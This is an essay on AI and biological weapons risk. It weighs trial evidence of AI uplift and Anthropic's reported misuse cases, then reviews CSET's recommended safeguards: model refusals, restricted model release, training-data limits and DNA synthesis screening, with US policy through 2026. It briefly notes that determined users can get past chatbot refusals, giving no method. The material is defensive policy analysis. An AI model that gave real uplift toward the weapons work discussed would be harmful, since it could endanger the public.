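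Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. The trial's participants mostly used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 becoming available in the trial's last few weeks. These models are now more than a year old. Models have since improved substantially but unevenly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's newest flagship was highly capable in biology, but not a clear leap beyond its recent predecessors.

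### Controlling the equipment

An AI system that runs the laboratory could spare its user from learning manual skills. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built such a system, AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and operate the instruments. Turner (2026) pointed out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, not cells or animals, and did not compare novices with and without the system.

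Developers have also started to test this ability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory evaluation of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could complete alone, using harmless organisms. This is another test of capability, because a simulation leaves out the spills, contamination and broken machines that make real experiments difficult.

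AutoDNA therefore meets Batalis's condition about equipment in a narrow sense. The person making the request needs less skill, but only because experts have already set up the laboratory, so a novice without access to such a facility gains nothing.

### Evidence from actual misuse

Trials can't show what people do with AI outside a study. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which working scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. Two involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one involved the immune defenses of poxviruses, and two involved toxins. Anthropic does not say the scientists intended harm.

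The help varied a lot. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages about bird flu with two of Anthropic's weaker models, and Anthropic judged the uplift to be mostly clerical. In another, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. In 2023, Batalis expected chatbots to save experts time on routine tasks. If the hypothesis was good, proposing it goes well beyond that.

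These cases can't show how much difference Claude made, because there is no comparison with what the same scientists would have done without it. They also can't establish the scientists' intent, or whether anyone carried out the planned experiments successfully. Anthropic chose notable examples from activity it had detected on its own service, so they are weak evidence of how common misuse is. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of imminent threats. But it also says that its 2025 models were clearly unable to give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research, and that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current ones.

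### What remains of CSET's distinction

CSET was right to insist that capability and usefulness are different. The models that outperformed most virologists on troubleshooting questions did not measurably increase how many novices completed the core laboratory tasks. The physical work also remains a barrier. Active Site gave participants a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and over 90% of participants still failed to complete the core tasks.

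Information and laboratory skill are less separate than they were, though. In 2023 Batalis considered it unclear whether chatbots had any advantage over an internet search, but they now have a large one for difficult biological problems on a computer. Her account also gives too little weight to laboratory failures caused by bad plans, which better models can prevent. Her judgment that novices were unlikely to use BDTs successfully now depends on agents being unreliable, which is a much less durable obstacle than a lack of manual skill.

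The evidence is weakest for experts, whose use of AI may pose the greatest risk. The Los Alamos and Active Site trials tested novices, but Batalis's analysis suggests that experts have more to gain from design tools. A repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models would probably find a larger benefit for novices, especially in DNA assembly, where wrong advice from the 2025 models badly hindered participants.

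## Which safeguards CSET favours

Batalis's 2024 toolkit sets out a method for choosing safeguards. Policymakers first name the scenario they want to prevent, either a deliberate attack or a laboratory accident. Then they find a step where they could interrupt it, and finally they choose a measure. The scenario comes first because some measures work for only one of the two. For example, the threat of getting caught might deter an attacker but can't prevent an accident.

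Most of the options come from other experts, and Batalis leaves policymakers to decide "which, if any" to use. She supports the general approach more firmly than she supports most of the individual measures.

### Measures along the path

At the first step, when someone has only an idea, governments might discourage an attack by improving biosurveillance (spotting unusual disease early) and bioattribution (working out where a pathogen came from). People who expect to fail or be caught have less reason to try. Some attackers wouldn't be deterred, but better surveillance would also help with natural outbreaks.

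During planning, model safeguards can limit what AI tools provide, and training can help scientists design safer experiments. Most academic researchers then need a grant, which lets the government impose safety conditions. US oversight relies heavily on these conditions. Of the five federal mechanisms Batalis reviews, only the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, applies regardless of who pays for the research. She suggests that private funders could add their own safety reviews.

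In the physical phase, which starts with obtaining materials, suppliers could check customers who order other sensitive materials besides screening DNA orders, and companies that do laboratory work could check their clients. In 2024, cloud laboratories, which run experiments remotely for customers, did not have to meet biosecurity standards, though many leading ones had adopted their own. Batalis mentions having people approve requested experiments and keeping logs that could help investigators later.

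If an attacker makes a pathogen or toxin, the main safeguard left before release is detection by intelligence or law enforcement agencies. Batalis cites a proposal for a National Intelligence Manager for Biological Threats, who would help combine information from different agencies. To prevent accidents, she suggests more support for institutions' biosafety officers, who are often short of resources, and reporting systems that don't punish people for disclosing mistakes. Little is known about how often containment fails, and people who fear blame are unlikely to report failures.

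Once a disease is spreading, its origin matters much less. Early detection, adaptable vaccines and broad-spectrum treatments help in every case. CSET quotes Batalis telling Axios that better biological data, analyzed with AI, "might be the difference between managing a really small outbreak" and a much bigger problem.

### Using imperfect measures now

Batalis recommends adopting "today's imperfect but feasible safeguards" while developing better ones. Her example is rules that apply only to a list of named pathogens. A list leaves out some harmful agents, including any that don't exist yet, but it still reduces risk compared with having no oversight. She also accepts safeguards that hinder research somewhat if the effect on useful work is minor or the potential harm is especially severe, as with smallpox.

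Layering makes this rule more attractive. Three independent barriers that each stop half of all attempts would together stop seven in eight, but real barriers aren't independent. A scientist with a good university post might pass the checks at an AI company, a DNA supplier and a contract laboratory because of that post, so a third credential check adds less than a third independent barrier would. Batalis doesn't estimate how much each measure would reduce risk or what it would cost, so policymakers who accept her whole argument would still have to work out what to fund first.

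She appears to take the same general view in her December 2025 op-ed with Venkatram, since CSET's summary of it mentions both the need for safeguards and the promise of new tools.

### Model safeguards

Batalis wants governments to pursue model safeguards alongside other measures, because these safeguards prevent only some kinds of biological harm. A committed person may get past a chatbot's refusal, but early evidence suggested that doing so takes extra time and effort, and a less motivated person may give up.

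Some of these safeguards work only if the developer keeps control of the model. People can download an open model, alter it and run it where nobody is watching. Many biological design tools are open because the academic groups that built them value openness and often can't afford to host a secure service. If governments required closed models, these groups might need money for infrastructure and staff.

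The overlap between useful and harmful abilities is a harder problem. A chatbot that won't discuss past bioweapons attacks is less useful mainly to a few biosecurity researchers, a kind of loss Batalis thinks may be acceptable. But scientists use design tools because they can manipulate biological systems. As with the model that stabilizes proteins, developers may be unable to remove the dangerous ability without removing the useful one.

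The case for relying on model safeguards is stronger now than when she wrote this. AI agents can operate some biological tools, so a chatbot's refusal could keep a novice from using an open design tool they couldn't run alone. It would do much less to stop an expert. Developers have also begun to restrict whole models. In April 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, and offered it only to "qualified customers" with strong internal controls. A *TIME* article on the trend, republished by Jaano Junction as *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, quoted James Diggans, a reviewer of the toolkit who works at the DNA company Twist Bioscience. He said chatbots' refusals to answer some questions about viruses were frustrating for researchers, but "the right thing to do".

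Restricted release partly addresses the overlap problem, because a company can give trusted scientists a useful ability while withholding it from everyone else. But the company then has to decide whom to trust, and Batalis told *TIME* that "legitimate" researchers are harder to define outside US institutions, which could be unfair to scientists elsewhere. She also contrasted biology with hacking, where attacks are common: "We just don't have that same sample size with the biological risks." That makes it hard to tell how much harm a restriction prevents.

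Others objected to companies making these decisions at all. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said governments don't let companies decide how much pollution to put in drinking water. *TIME* also cited Epoch AI's estimate that open models had historically trailed closed ones by three to seven months. Restricting the leading models may therefore delay wide access by only months. This supports Batalis's view that other safeguards are necessary, though a delay is still valuable if governments use it to build those safeguards.

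### Limits on training data

Batalis and Venkatram were more skeptical about restricting the data used to train biological models. In their reply to NIST, they argued that a model's performance depends on the quantity, quality and diversity of its data. Pathogen genomes have obvious potential for misuse, but scientists also use them to monitor new variants. Data on toxic chemicals can help scientists choose drugs with fewer side effects. Removing a class of molecules could backfire by creating a "blind spot", so that the model doesn't learn to avoid those molecules.

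CSET analysts would prefer the government to improve biological data, partly because China has a national strategy for collecting it. They note that protein structures already have a standardized, well-organized database, but gene-expression data is scattered across smaller databases that each record it differently. They suggest that NIST could set common standards for collecting data and protecting databases.

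Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their co-authors have proposed controls on a narrow class of pathogen data. Their disagreement with CSET's analysts is fairly small, because such controls would leave most biological data open, as the analysts want. Batalis and Venkatram warn mainly against broad limits, and they concede that policymakers might be able to single out a small group of especially risky data, such as certain genetic sequences from pathogens and toxins that the government already regulates. Batalis's toolkit, published the same day, lists customer screening for sensitive biological datasets as an option.

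The remaining disagreement is whether to control that small subset. The Johns Hopkins group would, while Batalis and Venkatram stress that drawing the line for other data will be "subjective and imprecise". This is a weak reason to wait by Batalis's own rule, since she defends lists of pathogens that are also imprecise. One of her objections to filtering is that users can retrain an open model on data its developer left out. Access controls also address this objection, because users would first have to get that data.

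Data controls can't do much about data that people have already copied, so they would matter most for new data. They seem consistent with CSET's principles if they stay narrow and scientists responding to an outbreak can get access quickly.

### Screening DNA orders

CSET's analysts were most enthusiastic about synthesis screening, which experts had been recommending for nearly two decades. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) recall in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting in 2006. The US health department issued guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, but companies could ignore it. Most commercial providers had nevertheless committed to screening by joining an industry consortium.

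President Biden's October 2023 order went further by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In its response, CSET was "particularly excited" about this requirement, but pointed out that it would not affect a lone attacker who has no federal grant or doesn't use one for the attack. Policymakers worried about such an attacker need a law that makes screening universal. Batalis added in the toolkit that a company could choose not to screen if it was willing to give up federally funded customers.

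Even a universal law would have to define what companies should look for. Scientists don't know what many genetic sequences do, and the risk from a given sequence depends on how someone uses it. On CSET's June 2024 panel, Batalis called deciding "where and how to draw that line" a "really big question". AI could help by predicting which sequences are harmful, but somebody would still have to set the levels of predicted harm and confidence at which a company holds an order.

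Screening customers is at least as difficult. A company has to establish that the customer exists, has suitable credentials and has a valid need for the order. Scientists often change institutions, and a reviewer may never have heard of a new startup or a small foreign university. Sarah Carter told the same panel that companies had very few resources for making these decisions.

Batalis and Venkatram returned to the problem in an April 2025 op-ed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which CSET's *How to stop bioterrorists from buying dangerous DNA* (2025) summarizes. According to an excerpt in UNDEF's *Cómo impedir que los bioterroristas compren ADN peligroso*, they called it "subjective" to judge whether a legitimate researcher is "good enough" to receive a sequence of concern. They expected this to get harder as the list of sequences grows. One suggestion in the toolkit is a central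 verification system, which would save companies from each investigating the same customer and might reveal worrying patterns across several suppliers.

### How much coverage is enough?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes a stronger case for screening than CSET does. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls synthetic DNA the most promising place to intervene right now. A company can see from an order what the customer wants and who they are, so it can stop a dangerous order before shipping and report the customer to the police. IFP sees this as a way to gain time while governments improve their defenses.

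IFP supports mandatory screening but would count less than full coverage as success. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restates the strategy's goals for 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own lab) should screen both orders and customers. In realistic tests, 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern. Genetic material should remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy, and attackers should find it hard to tell which companies might let an order through.

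If the 90% applies to the companies that screen, and attackers spread their orders evenly across companies, meeting both of IFP's minimum targets would catch about 72% of dangerous orders. That would be a useful barrier, so CSET's rule about imperfect measures supports IFP here, but it would be far from complete, which supports CSET's warning against relying too heavily on screening.

An 80% target for companies also differs from a rule that covers most research. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimated that the federal government funds 75% of life sciences research, and called the rest a "25% risk gap". But the share of research doesn't measure the share of risk, because a rule for grantees could cover three-quarters of research and still miss most of the lone attackers CSET was worried about. A company that screens every customer would at least check those attackers'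 orders.

The grantee rule probably protects more than its wording suggests, because a company that builds a screening system to keep its federally funded customers may find it simplest to screen all its customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases worldwide, and argue that US requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The "about half" figure depends on companies applying the same standards to other customers, which a rule limited to grantees doesn't guarantee.

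CSET and IFP differ more about priorities than about whether to screen. IFP puts synthesis screening first, while Batalis treats it as one part of a broader system and doesn't rank the parts. Even on her account, screening looks like a good early priority because it works whether or not an attacker used AI. The organizers of GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* likewise say that support for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, and they call the evidence on AI's present-day threat "genuinely mixed".

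### US policy since 2023

Besides its screening provisions, Biden's order commissioned two studies of how AI affects biorisk, one from the Department of Homeland Security and one from the National Academies. It also set a lower computing threshold for reporting models trained on biological data than for general-purpose models. The White House science office published a screening framework in April 2024, and the requirement for federally funded researchers was due to take effect on April 26, 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

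By then President Trump had withdrawn the 2023 order, which put the framework's status in doubt. On May 5, 2025, nine days after the planned start date, Trump signed a new order on the safety of biological research. It required the science office to update the framework, according to EBRC's *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025). Mehta and Hopkins say the order also called for stronger enforcement and for considering requirements for the private sector. CSIS noted that the administration's AI Action Plan, which followed in July, supported investment in biosecurity.

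The new screening policy took another 18 months. The government published it on November 5, 2026, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders. The requirements phase in over 340 days, so the last should take effect in October 2027, almost four years after Biden's order.

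This policy moves screening from a voluntary practice toward one that the government verifies, but it still applies only to people with federal funding, which is the main gap CSET identified in 2023. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026 to cover the private sector as well. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to do so, and Twist Bioscience is among the companies that endorsed it. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close the gap and that the necessary text already exists. The European Union is considering a broader rule that would require every company selling synthetic DNA or RNA there to screen, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue.

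Progress on CSET's other concerns is mixed. In 2023 its analysts asked whether the rules would cover benchtop synthesizers. The new policy covers new machines, but only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for older ones. NIST has been developing ways to measure what screening tools can detect, which should help companies move beyond fixed lists. But neither better sequence tests nor identity checks will show whether a customer has a good enough reason to receive a sequence.

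Funding may be the most immediate problem. The government gave NIST much of the work of enforcing the policy without enough money to do it, and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy doubted that the money would arrive in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected a large new workload for biosafety officers, whom Batalis had described two years earlier as short of resources. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the 2023 article on DNA orders with CSET's analysts, called screening necessary but "only one of many" measures, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.
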